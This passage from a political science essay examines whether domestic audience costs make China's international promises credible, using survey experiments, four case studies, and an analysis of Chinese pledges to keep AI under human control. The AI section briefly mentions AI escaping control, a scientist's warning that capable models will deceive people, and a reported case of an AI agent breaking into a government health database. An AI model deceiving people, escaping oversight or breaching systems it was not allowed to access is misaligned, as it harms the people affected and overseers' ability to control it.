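In the opening example, h was the chance that the audience hears of a breach. The 2016 ruling shows that people must also accept that their government did something wrong. If 90% of people hear about a ruling but only 10% of those see it as a broken commitment, h is effectively 0.09. That is too low to deter the leader in the example, even if those people are certain to punish the leader. A publicity campaign that convinces people their government did nothing wrong can therefore protect a leader as well as keeping the ruling quiet can.

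In Li and Chen's experiment, the share of people who heard of the broken promise and believed it (h) was close to 1, because everyone in the broken-promise group read a plain, neutral statement of the breach. If only half the public had heard of the breach and believed it, disapproval would have risen by about 3.7 points overall instead of 7.3. For a secret breach, the increase might be close to zero.

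Selective reporting makes matters worse. Suppose a neutral country and a rival are equally likely to be the one that accuses China of breaking a promise. If the public believes the neutral country, the punishment is 160, but if a rival makes the accusation, many people dismiss it and the punishment is only 40. The average is 100, as before, and the chance that the audience can punish the leader, k, is 0.3. (The numbers are invented.)

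| | Neutral accuser | Rival accuser |
|---|---|---|
| Expected punishment if h is 0.5 for both | 24 | 6 |
| Expected punishment if h is 0.2 for the neutral accuser and 0.8 for the rival | 9.6 | 9.6 |

The average value of h is 0.5 in both rows. In the first row, a leader who would gain 10 by breaking the promise keeps it if a neutral country is likely to make the accusation. In the second row, the leader breaks it whoever the accuser is. A foreign government that knew only the averages would expect a punishment of 15 and wrongly trust the promise.

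Censorship also takes the Chinese government little extra effort in any single case, because it already employs the censors and controls the newspapers. The burden of preventing punishment, s in the earlier example, may be much smaller for a story about a trade ruling than for a crowd outside an embassy. It would probably grow if many people already knew and cared about the promise, since they might notice that the news had stopped covering it.

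A promise would therefore be more likely to create a public audience cost in China if the government had announced it clearly at home and someone Chinese people trust could report a breach. The United States is not well suited to reporting one, because Chinese readers have the most reason to dismiss its accusations, even though these may get more newspaper coverage than other countries' accusations do.

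## Whether costs for empty threats carry over to promises of restraint

Li and Chen's respondents objected to a broken promise to send peacekeepers. But a government that breaks a promise of restraint takes an action it had promised not to take, often at a rival's expense. People who want China to be tougher on Japan or the United States may welcome this.

Their delight doesn't rule out an audience cost. Suppose that seizing a reef would raise a leader's approval by 10 points if the leader had promised nothing, but by only 7 points if the leader had promised to leave the reef alone. (The numbers are invented.) Breaking the promise loses the leader 3 points, which is an audience cost, but seizing the reef still raises approval by 7 points, so the audience cost doesn't deter the leader. In the earlier calculation, the 10 points are part of b, the gain from breaking the promise. To deter the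 leader, the penalty for inconsistency has to outweigh both those 10 points and the value of the reef itself.

When a leader backs down from a threat, a nationalist public dislikes the retreat itself and may also dislike that the leader broke their word, so both reactions give the leader reason to carry out the threat.

### Backing out and backing in

If people object to inconsistency itself, they should punish a president who goes to war after promising to stay out, as well as one who threatens war and then does nothing. Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, call the first "backing in" and the second "backing out". Abraham Lincoln backed in when he ordered an attack on Southern forces in 1861, a few months after declaring there would be no invasion.

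In a 2014 experiment, 2,226 Americans read a story much like Tomz's, in which one country invades its neighbour. The president either threatened to send troops or said that the United States would stay out, and then either sent troops or didn't. Some respondents also read that the president had changed course because of new information, and that military experts agreed.

| What the president said | What the president did | Approval | Approval if the president cited new information |
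|---|---|---|---|
| Would stay out | Stayed out | 51% | – |
| Would send troops | Stayed out | 29% | 65% |
| Would send troops | Sent troops | 53% | – |
| Would stay out | Sent troops | 41% | 51% |

Breaking the threat reduced approval by 22 points, and breaking the promise reduced it by 12. Citing new information more than offset the penalty for breaking the threat and removed nearly all of the penalty for breaking the promise. A Chinese leader would have little trouble finding such information, since almost any foreign patrol or arms sale could serve.

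Levy and colleagues suggest two reasons why people were more forgiving of the broken promise. Respondents may have taken "we will stay out" to mean "we will stay out for now". They were also more likely to assume, without being told, that a president who sent troops after all had learned something new.

Backing out of a threat raised the share of people who thought the president incompetent by more than 30 points, but backing in, or intervening after promising to stay out, raised it by only 8. If party elites react the same way, doubts about competence, one of Weeks's two reasons for punishing a leader, will give leaders little reason to keep a promise of restraint. Respondents did think both kinds of reversal would make other countries less likely to believe the president in future.

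The 12-point penalty may also overstate the audience cost. It compares a president who broke a promise with one who carried out a threat, and people may give the second president credit for consistency. If 47% would have approved of a president who sent troops without saying anything beforehand, then breaking the promise lowered approval by only 6 points, and the other 6 were a reward for following through. The experiment didn't include such a president, so it can't separate the penalty from the reward.

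The penalty for backing in may not be stable either. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) describes a repeat of the experiment in July and August 2021. Americans again punished a president who backed out, but they did not support one who backed in any less than one who behaved consistently. Many experiments have found that people punish empty threats, but for broken promises of restraint there is one positive result and one failure to repeat it.

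Neither experiment involved a promise to a rival. The president was speaking to Americans at least as much as to foreigners, and no other country gave up anything in return. If a Chinese leader promised Washington to hold back, many Chinese people might see the promise itself as a concession and be glad to see it broken.

### People who already know what they want

Stephen Chaudoin tested how much people's own policy views matter in *Promises or Policies?* (2014), a survey experiment with Americans on trade. People with firm views about trade barriers barely reacted when they learned that a new barrier would break an international agreement. Those without firm views disapproved more.

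People who want a trade barrier will probably accept a broken agreement to get one. People who oppose it already disapprove of the leader, so breaking the agreement adds little to their disapproval. The audience cost therefore has to come from people who neither want nor oppose the barrier.

This may explain why Li and Chen found a penalty in their peacekeeping story, where respondents had no strong preference between sending troops and staying out. It also implies that the penalty will be smallest on the issues where other countries most want reassurance. Chinese people have had firm views about Taiwan and the Senkaku Islands since school, but few have any about insulating foam, so a leader could expect more trouble for breaking a promise about foam, provided people noticed.

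Policymakers may take promises more seriously than the public does. Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor (2017), in *No False Promises*, surveyed 95 Americans with an average of 22 years' experience in trade policy, including former members of Congress and senior Treasury officials. The respondents were less willing to join a trade agreement if there was a 50% chance that their own country would later break it, even if the agreement had no formal means of punishing violators. The most patient respondents were especially wary, which suggests they were thinking about long-term damage.

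If Chinese officials think the same way, they would keep their government from making some promises it expected to break. But officials who are reluctant to make a false promise may not be willing to punish their leader for making one. The damage these Americans feared could also have come entirely from abroad.

### What makes foreigners believe an assurance

If domestic punishment does little to make promises of restraint credible, people who believe those promises must have other reasons. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) tested two possible reasons, a country's military power and its record of keeping earlier deals.

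In a 2018 survey, 1,028 Americans advised the US government in an imaginary crisis set in 2025. China demands that the United States recognise its claim to the Senkakus. It threatens to harass American forces in the East China Sea if Washington refuses, and promises peaceful relations if Washington agrees. The scenario varied whether China or the United States was the stronger military power in the region. In every version, China had agreed in 2020 to divide the Paracel Islands with Vietnam, but the versions differed on whether it had since kept to the deal or pressed Vietnam for more.

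The table gives the change in the average answer. Respondents rated credibility on a five-point scale and willingness to resist on a four-point scale.

| What respondents read | China's promise of restraint is credible | China's threat is credible | The United States should resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is the stronger power | −0.18 | +0.40 | −0.18 |
| China kept its deal with Vietnam | +0.34 | No clear change | −0.29 |

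Greater power made China's threat more believable but its promise less so, because a stronger country risks less by making further demands. A record of restraint made the promise more believable without weakening the threat, and made respondents about 13% less willing to resist.

These effects are modest, but respondents had read about a single deal that had lasted only five years, and a longer record might have larger effects. The result about power is discouraging for China, because its promises need more support from its past behaviour as its forces grow.

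A government's record of keeping promises can also restrain it, even if nobody at home would object to a breach. If China breaks a promise to Vietnam, other countries will trust its next promise less, and it may have to concede more to get a deal. This penalty fails if the government no longer cares about the next deal or nobody finds out about the breach.

Cebul and colleagues think audience costs are at best an indirect way to make assurances credible. However, their experiment didn't vary whether China's leader could be punished at home, so it can't show that a good record matters more than the risk of such punishment. Andrew Kydd and Roseanne McManus have modelled assurances in which leaders pay a domestic penalty for breaking their word, but they assume this penalty rather than test for it.

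Democracies also struggle to make credible assurances. Muammar Gaddafi repeatedly sought American assurances against regime change before he dismantled Libya's nuclear programme in 2003. American elections and a free press did not stop the United States from joining the military campaign against him in 2011.

### Climate promises and other countries' failures

A promise to cut emissions is a promise of restraint. In *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement*, Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer (2019) surveyed 3,000 people in China and 3,007 in the United States about such promises. Each person chose five times between two possible climate agreements, which differed in features such as household cost, legal force and which large emitters took part. Most respondents first saw figures on how much coal their own country and others had been burning.

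Support in both countries depended heavily on what an agreement contained. The most popular version won support about 80% of the time in China and 90% in the United States, while the least popular won 25% and 15%. But learning that other countries were burning more coal did not substantially reduce support for the most popular versions. The largest reported fall was 12 percentage points, after people read about rising British coal use, and support still stayed above 75%. Chinese respondents hardly reacted to what other countries did.

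This is encouraging for the Paris Agreement, but it isn't a test of audience costs, because it was other countries that failed and respondents judged agreements instead of their own leaders. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer suggest that later research should examine whether people turn against their own government when it weakens its pledge.

Most of the Chinese respondents did not recognise from the figures they were shown that China's coal use had risen. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer suspect that China's political climate is the reason, though some respondents may have been looking at a small dip in 2011 and 2012. People who don't register unwelcome figures even when shown them are unlikely to notice their government breaking an emissions pledge.

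Chinese respondents also cared more than Americans about an agreement's legal status. A binding treaty might therefore matter more to them than a statement at a press conference, if they knew about it.

A promise may also increase public support for the policy it calls for, so that more people object if the government drops that policy. In American experiments, *International commitments and domestic opinion* (Tingley and Tomz, 2020) found much higher support for emissions controls when the US government had joined the Paris Agreement, although the targets were voluntary. The Chinese government could encourage such support by publicising a promise at home. But as the experiments with state television showed, it could probably also reduce that support again, at least for a while.

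### Which governments cooperate

Brett Ashley Leeds (1999), in *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation*, found that two democracies or two autocracies cooperate more readily than a democracy and an autocracy do. This complicates the idea that domestic punishment makes promises of restraint credible, since one might then expect countries whose leaders are easier to punish to cooperate more.

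Her model considers how well leaders can commit to a policy, survive its failure and adjust when circumstances change. An autocrat can usually change course more easily than an elected leader. A democracy paired with an autocracy, as the United States is with China, therefore risks being stuck with a policy after its partner has changed course. The finding resembles Perry's on disputes between democracies and autocracies with strong parties.

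In *Autocracies and International Cooperation* (2014), Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez compared types of autocracy, expecting more cooperation from governments whose leaders were accountable to others, could not easily change policy and were fairly open about what they were doing. Single-party regimes, which fit this description better than personalist ones, did cooperate more. If Xi has made China more personalist, its partners should expect less cooperation than Mattes and Rodríguez found among single-party regimes.

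But cooperation in these data includes friendly acts that governments have little temptation to reverse, such as state visits and offers of talks. Single-party regimes may also cooperate more because they have larger bureaucracies or steadier policies, whether or not anyone would punish the leader for breaking a promise.

Records of treaty compliance bear more directly on the question, but they have their own selection problem. A government that signs only treaties it would have obeyed anyway can have a better compliance rate than one that signs many demanding treaties, even though its promises may not have changed its behavior. Chyzh (2014), in *Can You Trust a Dictator*, therefore studied autocracies' decisions to sign treaties together with their decisions to comply, and concluded that the constraints that make governments credible and compliant may not be unique to democracies. This supports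 Weeks's general view, though it leaves open who imposes those constraints in China.

### Four Chinese promises

China's record gives more direct evidence of what happens at home when other countries accuse it of breaking its word. The four promises below concern military bases, computer hacking, political freedom and a banned chemical. Four cases can't show how often China keeps its promises, especially since these are well known because of alleged breaches, and promises it keeps attract much less attention. Because of the selection problem that Schultz pointed out, a lack of punishment also doesn't prove that leaders had nothing to fear.

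### The Spratly Islands

On 25 September 2015, Xi Jinping said at the White House, alongside President Obama, that China did not "intend to pursue militarization" of the Spratly Islands. China had been turning seven reefs there into artificial islands, which alarmed the United States and neighbours that claim the same reefs. Xi did not define militarisation, and he stated an intention rather than a guarantee.

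In December 2016, the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, a project of a Washington think tank, published satellite images of what appeared to be anti-aircraft guns and other defensive weapons on all seven islands. In 2018, American news outlets, citing US intelligence, reported anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles on the three largest. On any ordinary reading, China had done what Xi said it did not intend to do.

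At home, however, Chinese officials described the weapons as necessary defences on Chinese territory and accused the United States of militarising the area with its patrols. China's defence ministry compared the guns to a slingshot that a householder gets ready when someone is making threats at the front door. In October 2017, Xi's report to the Party Congress listed the building work among the achievements of his first five years, and the congress wrote his name into the party's constitution.

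There is no sign that anyone in China punished Xi for inconsistency. Many people had probably never heard of his promise, and those who had could accept the official account of what it meant. A public that was proud of the islands had little reason to look for a breach. The party publicized the same policy that foreigners called a broken promise, so Xi very likely gained more approval at home than he lost.

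China also had strong reasons to arm the islands regardless of opinion at home, because they extend the reach of its forces far into the South China Sea. The foreign response was slow and fairly mild. The United States withdrew China's invitation to a naval exercise in 2018 and restricted exports to 24 Chinese companies in 2020, when the missiles had been on the islands for two years.

### Commercial cyber theft

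On the same day in 2015, Xi and Obama announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets to help its own companies. This promise was more precise than the one about the Spratlys. It still allowed ordinary spying on governments, and the two can be hard to tell apart when the target is a company that makes weapons.

China seems to have kept this promise in part, for a time. In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), the security company FireEye reported a steep fall in successful intrusions by groups it believed were based in China. But the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. By late 2018, American officials were openly accusing China of breaking the agreement. That December, US prosecutors charged two men over a long hacking campaign against technology companies and others, and linked the campaign to China's Ministry of State Security.

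The Chinese government has always denied stealing trade secrets and presents China as a leading victim of hacking. State media could therefore report the 2015 agreement as a success for Chinese diplomacy without admitting that China had anything to stop. A reader who believed that China had never stolen trade secrets would have had no way to notice a breach. Again, no Chinese leader is known to have suffered at home over the agreement.

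Foreign pressure fits the timing better. The United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in 2014 and threatened sanctions in the weeks before Xi's visit. When the two countries began a trade war in 2018, China had less goodwill to protect.

Changes inside China may also explain some of the fall. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on corruption, which would have made it harder for military hackers to take on private work. Hacking may also have moved to more skilled civilian agencies that were less likely to be caught, in which case some of the apparent restraint was only better concealment.

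### The Joint Declaration on Hong Kong

China promised in the Sino-British Joint Declaration, a 1984 treaty with Britain, that Hong Kong would keep a high degree of autonomy in everything except defence and foreign affairs after its return to China in 1997. China also promised to preserve Hong Kong's economic and social systems, and freedoms such as speech and assembly, for 50 years.

Unlike the other three promises, this one had a large domestic audience that badly wanted the government to keep it. Several million people in Hong Kong had a personal stake in the treaty, and until recently a free press could tell them about any breach.

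For a while, this audience had some success. About half a million people marched against a national security bill in July 2003, and the Hong Kong government dropped it. Even larger protests in 2019 ended a plan to allow extraditions to the mainland. That November, pro-democracy candidates won a huge majority of the city's district council seats.

But these people could punish only local politicians. They had no say over who ruled in Beijing, and Beijing's leaders could change the rules. In June 2020 China's legislature imposed a national security law without going through Hong Kong's own legislature. The following year it rewrote the election rules to exclude candidates it considered unpatriotic. Britain declared China in continuing breach of the treaty. In the earlier calculation, h was close to 1 in Hong Kong, but k, the chance that the audience could punish the leader responsible, was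 close to zero.

On the mainland, state media presented the 2019 protesters as violent separatists with foreign backing. China's foreign ministry had dismissed the Joint Declaration in 2017 as a historical document with no practical significance. The government maintains that it has kept its word and that Britain has no right to supervise Hong Kong. A mainland audience that accepted these claims would see the new law as a defence of the country, and might have been angrier if the government had given in.

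China may have kept the promise for as long as it did because doing so was useful. Hong Kong's economy was nearly a fifth the size of the mainland's in 1997 but less than 3% by 2020. China had also hoped that a free Hong Kong would make reunification more attractive to Taiwan, but by 2019 that looked unlikely. As the benefits of restraint shrank, the protests made restraint look more dangerous to Beijing. Foreign punishment, including American sanctions on officials and a British offer of residence to many Hong Kong people, did not lead Beijing to reverse its decision to end that restraint.

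### CFC-11

CFC-11 is a gas that factories once used widely to make insulating foam. It damages the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that almost every country has joined, required China to stop producing it by 2010.

In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that global emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, apparently because someone in eastern Asia was making the gas again. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam makers who admitted to using it. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% to 60% of the global rise to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

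The Chinese government questioned whether illegal use was common enough to explain the figures, but it inspected more than a thousand companies, destroyed illegal production equipment and tightened monitoring. In 2020 a court in Zhejiang province sent a factory boss to prison for ten months. Measurements published in 2021 showed that by 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen to about their level before the rise.

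China corrected this breach within about two years, but the case differs from the Spratlys. Nothing suggests that national leaders had ordered the cheating, which saved small factories money but did not increase China's power. The government could tell its people that a few criminals had broken Chinese law. It gave up very little by enforcing the ban, and nationalists were unlikely to complain.

Scientists could also measure the gas from outside China, without Beijing's permission. The evidence came from researchers and campaigners, and it embarrassed China in front of nearly every other government, so Chinese officials could not easily dismiss it as an American attack. These researchers and campaigners resemble the trusted accusers that Chung's research on trade disputes suggests Chinese readers would take seriously.

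Even in this case, the people punished for the breach were factory owners. Chinese citizens had good reason to want the ban enforced, because the ozone layer protects them too, but there is no evidence that they blamed Xi for letting enforcement lapse or that he acted because he feared they would. Foreign detection of the breach and the low cost of compliance are enough to explain what he did.

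## What follows for Chinese pledges on AI

Scientists detected illegal production of CFC-11 in China because the gas drifted out of the country. If the Chinese army let software choose targets without a human's approval, no similar trace would leave the country, and other countries might not find out until there was a war. No study has tested whether anyone in China would punish a leader for breaking a promise about AI, so any answer has to rely on research into other promises and on what the two governments have published.

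### What China has promised

Chinese leaders have said a great deal about AI safety, but they have made few promises that anyone could catch them breaking.

China's clearest pledge on AI concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use them, and that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. CCTV's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), an episode of a world affairs programme on Chinese state television, repeated both points in October 2026. The Chinese government therefore doesn't seem to think the understanding lapsed when Biden left office.

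In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed safety commitments that an industry alliance had drawn up. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their systems and support safety research. A company that never set up a safety team would clearly be in breach. But the commitments don't name a level of danger at which a company must stop. They are also promises by companies, so Xi would not be breaking his word if one of them skipped a test.

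The next promises were made during Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), the state news agency's Chinese-language list of the visit's eight results, puts AI seventh. The two countries agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, hold the next round in November and open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, told CCTV he understood that the channel was already working. But public statements did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

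Two further statements followed Xi's meeting with President Trump in Shenzhen that November. These are the main pledges so far:

| Pledge | Who published it | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) | Both governments | Official doctrine, but hardly the systems themselves |
| Company safety commitments (2024) | A Chinese industry alliance | Safety teams and any test results the companies release |
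| AI dialogue (September 2026) | Both governments | Whether the meetings happen |
| AI incident channel (September 2026) | Both governments | Whether anyone answers, but not whether China reports every incident |
| AI "always under human control" (November 2026) | China | Almost nothing |
| Humans take part in military decisions (November 2026) | Neither government in a written statement from the talks | Almost nothing |

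The promises that outsiders can check most easily, to hold meetings and answer messages, require very little restraint.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

China published its official account of the Shenzhen talks the same day, 19 November. In that account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. This comes at the end of a paragraph of his remarks, after drugs, illegal migrants and telephone fraud. The agreements between the two sides come later in the account and don't include AI. Read strictly, Xi's statement on AI is his opinion of what both countries ought to do, which is weaker than a promise about what China will do.

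The next day, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described something more specific in a television interview. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". (SI stands for superintelligence, the US government's official name for AI since September.) He also said that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that no major operation should be launched without human involvement.

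These versions don't mean the same thing. Suppose an officer sends a swarm of drones to attack a port, and the software chooses each target. The last version allows this because a human launched the operation, but the attack breaches the first version because the software made military decisions without a human. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

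The Chinese account contains nothing about military decisions. Bessent may still have described a real agreement, because the two governments often publicise different parts of the same talks. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, China announced an AI dialogue and the United States at first issued no similar statement, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Four months later both governments confirmed the dialogue.

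Another announcement from May is perhaps a closer parallel. The White House said China would buy more than $17 billion of American farm products a year, but China had not confirmed this. In Michigan Public's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026), the analyst Gabriel Wildau suggested that Chinese leaders would rather be seen as buying what China needs than as making a commitment. They may likewise be willing to keep officers in charge of military AI but not want this to be an obligation to Washington.

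### How much a breach would cost

Weeks argues that a promise creates an audience cost only if a group at home is able and willing to punish the leader, objects to the broken promise itself and not just the policy, and has power that outsiders can see.

The second of these is a problem for the statement about human control. If a Chinese AI system escaped control and hurt people, Chinese leaders would face public anger even if Xi had never made the statement. The audience cost is only the extra anger over the broken promise, which might be small.

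A more basic problem with the military agreement is that the Chinese public may not know it exists. Xi could also easily deny having agreed to what Bessent described, since no Chinese document would show otherwise. If anything, the announcement leaves Trump more exposed to audience costs than Xi, because American newspapers can hold his administration to Bessent's words.

The earlier calculation, in which h was the chance that the audience hears of a breach and accepts it as one, shows how quickly these weaknesses add up. For AI, h can be split into the chances that the breach comes to light, that people know about the promise, and that they accept that the leader broke it. The table uses invented values for the Chinese public and assumes that the public has a 0.2 chance (k) of being able to punish the leader and that the punishment (c) is 100.

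| | Statement on human control | Military agreement as it stands | Military agreement published in precise terms | The same, with inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach comes to light | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| People know about the promise | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| People accept that the leader broke it | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| h | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Expected punishment | 0.32 | 0.08 | 1.6 | 7.2 |

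A leader who would gain 10 by breaking the promise would break it in every column. Publication, precise terms and inspections together make the expected punishment 90 times larger, but it is still less than 10. If k were 0.3, the expected punishment in the last column would be 10.8, and the leader would keep the promise. The weakness of Chinese audiences therefore matters even for a very well-designed agreement.

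### Secrecy, vague wording and rivalry

A secret breach could be very hard to detect. The step at which an officer approves a target may be a few lines of software, which engineers could remove in a crisis and put back afterwards. Most of the people who knew would have ordered or made the change themselves, and they would not want to report it. An advanced model that a laboratory trains but never releases could be similarly hard to detect.

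Vague wording in a pledge protects a leader even when the facts come out. If an officer has five seconds to approve each target and approves all of them, people could argue either that a human is in control or that the software is. Chinese state media would argue the former, and few people would have the technical knowledge to dispute it. Weiss and Dafoe's experiments suggest that leaders who make vague statements can also win approval without much risk of punishment for doing nothing.

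Rivalry with the United States increases b, the gain from breaking the promise, because each government worries that the other will gain an advantage from faster weapons or better models. It also reduces c, because people are less likely to blame a leader for breaking a rule that seems to help a rival.

The Shenzhen talks took place amid considerable rivalry. The US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips the same week, and Bessent said after the talks that American laboratories had to stay ahead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Three days before the talks, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about a new AI supply-chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied that AI belongs to all humanity and that countries should not form closed, exclusive groups (Zeng 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*).

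Asia Times reported that before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators were saying Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared China was getting ahead. CCTV's October programme was more sympathetic to cooperation, but it illustrated the dangers of AI with American cases. In one, a US military report written with AI misidentified a merchant ship's cargo, and American forces nearly boarded the ship. In another, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health database. A viewer could easily conclude that AI needs controlling and that the Americans are the ones who need to do it. Someone who believed that would probably not be very upset to learn that China had kept a dangerous system of its own.

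### Who in China might object

Senior party officials are the people most likely to know what Xi agreed to. Yang and Wang name four who attended the Shenzhen talks, including Cai Qi of the Standing Committee and the foreign minister, Wang Yi. These officials almost certainly know about the promise, whatever the newspapers print. But Cai is a long-time associate of Xi's from their years in Fujian and Zhejiang provinces, and Xi has removed most of the people who could have threatened him.

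These officials might also dislike autonomous weapons for reasons unrelated to any promise. The party insists on absolute control of the army, and a weapon that can start a battle by itself reduces that control. A general who shared this view would oppose such weapons even without the Shenzhen talks, and one who wanted them would be pleased to see the agreement ignored, so the promise itself would make little difference to either.

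Ordinary Chinese people are generally enthusiastic about AI. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents said that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos interviews people online, and its Chinese respondents are more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. People can be enthusiastic about AI and still want safeguards. In a 2023 survey of 566 people by the Center for Long-term AI, a Chinese research group, more than 90% wanted an ethics and safety framework for every large model, but only about 27% supported an open letter's call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The respondents were not a representative sample.

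Neither survey asked whether people would mind if their government broke an international promise about AI. The nearest evidence comes from Li and Chen's peacekeeping story and Chaudoin's trade experiment, in which people without firm views on the policy objected to a broken commitment. Most Chinese people probably have no firm opinion about human approval of drone strikes, so a carefully worded survey might well find an audience cost for breaking a promise about AI. I expect the cost would shrink if respondents read that the promise was to the United States and that breaking it had put China ahead, but nobody has tested this.

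A smaller group has a professional interest in AI safety. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the science and industry ministries, the economic planning agency and the internet regulator supported China's side in the earlier AI talks. Quartz (2026) reported in July that China wanted technical talks instead of political ones. Officials who spend years on such talks would lose influence if the talks collapsed.

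China also has scientists who take the danger seriously. In 2025, several of them helped set up the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which represents China in international discussions of AI safety. Its leaders include Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Yao has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. Another leader, Zeng Yi, told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction.

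These people could tell Chinese leaders when a system was becoming dangerous, and their warnings would be harder to dismiss than American ones. But their influence depends on leaders wanting to listen. CnAISDA is a network of research institutions and has no power to stop a company or the army. Zeng can criticise AI in general quite safely, but accusing Xi of breaking his word would be much riskier.

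AI companies are less reliable supporters of such pledges. A firm that sells abroad has reason to seek a reputation for safety, and could lose foreign customers if China broke a well-known agreement. But it may also want fewer limits on what it can build, and companies might be the first to benefit if the government broke a promise of restraint.

### The case that China means it

One could object that this focus on punishment is misplaced, because Chinese leaders have shown in other ways that they want AI under control. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects the evidence for this view. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

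China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023 along with the United States. That year, its ambassador to the United Nations said people must always be able to press a stop button. At Davos in 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against reckless competition between countries. In July 2026, Xi himself told a conference in Shanghai that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI under human control.

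Xi used much the same phrase in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan 2026) reports that he also told Trump the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI. It would be odd for Xi to raise the subject three times in five months, twice with an American president who was resisting new limits, if Chinese leaders had no interest in it.

China's domestic rules are better evidence, because they place real burdens on Chinese companies. Since August 2023, a company that offers the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. In July 2024, the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system to oversee AI safety.

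I think this evidence shows that Chinese leaders want to control AI, at least inside China, but it is less clear what kind of control they want. The 2023 rules require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and much of the assessment is about what a model will say about politics. The rules also exempt systems that a laboratory develops but doesn't offer to the Chinese public, which could include its most powerful model. A government could enforce these rules strictly and still put no limits on how its army uses AI.

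The speeches serve other purposes too. *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era* (Ma, 2026) described Xi's appearance in Shanghai as a sign that China was making AI a pillar of its geopolitical strategy. At the same conference, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the global South. Many of them might like to hear a great power talk about sharing and safety. MIRI was also looking for encouraging statements, so its collection can't show how often Chinese officials have made discouraging ones.

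If Xi is sincere, the speeches and regulations show what he wants now. But they would do little to hold him, or a later leader, to human control if the army concluded in 2030 that waiting for an officer's approval would lose a war over Taiwan.

### Making a breach more costly at home

The easiest improvement would be for China to publish its commitments in Chinese where ordinary people will see them, as it has done with the nuclear understanding and the incident channel. An English version is much less useful. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) appeared on the Chinese military's English-language website, which few Chinese soldiers have reason to read. If the government also explained why human control was good for China, more people would support the policy itself, and some might object if it changed. State television could later argue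 the opposite only by contradicting its own recent broadcasts.

A personal endorsement by Xi can make officials and company executives more obedient, since those who know that he cares about human control will be reluctant to ignore it. But it also makes it more dangerous to point out that he has changed his mind. Xi made the statement about the Spratly Islands himself, and that didn't protect anyone who might have wanted to hold him to it. An endorsement may also lose its force when he leaves office.

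A party document could last longer than a speech. If the Central Committee or the 2027 Party Congress adopted a clear rule on human control of weapons, officials could quote it without seeming to criticise the leader. A later leader would inherit the rule and would have to explain why the party no longer believed it. This is an inference from how Chinese officials argue with each other, and the party has dropped inconvenient rules before. Such a rule would still be more impressive than another speech, especially if it covered the army.

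Domestic law works best against companies. A law that required independent tests before a company trained or released a very capable model would give a ministry staff, money and a reason to look for violations. China's response to CFC-11 suggests that it can enforce such a law when its leaders want to. But Chinese courts answer to the party and won't stop the leader or the army. So a law could make the 17 companies' commitments much more believable, but it would do little for a promise about nuclear weapons.

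Precise terms help in any country. For example, the pledge that "AI must always remain under human control" could become "a named officer must approve each strike before launch, and the army must keep the record for ten years". Some people would still argue about what counts as a strike, but a missing record would be hard to explain away. If China agreed to such a rule, that would also be a good sign that it intended to keep it. However, China or the United States may refuse.

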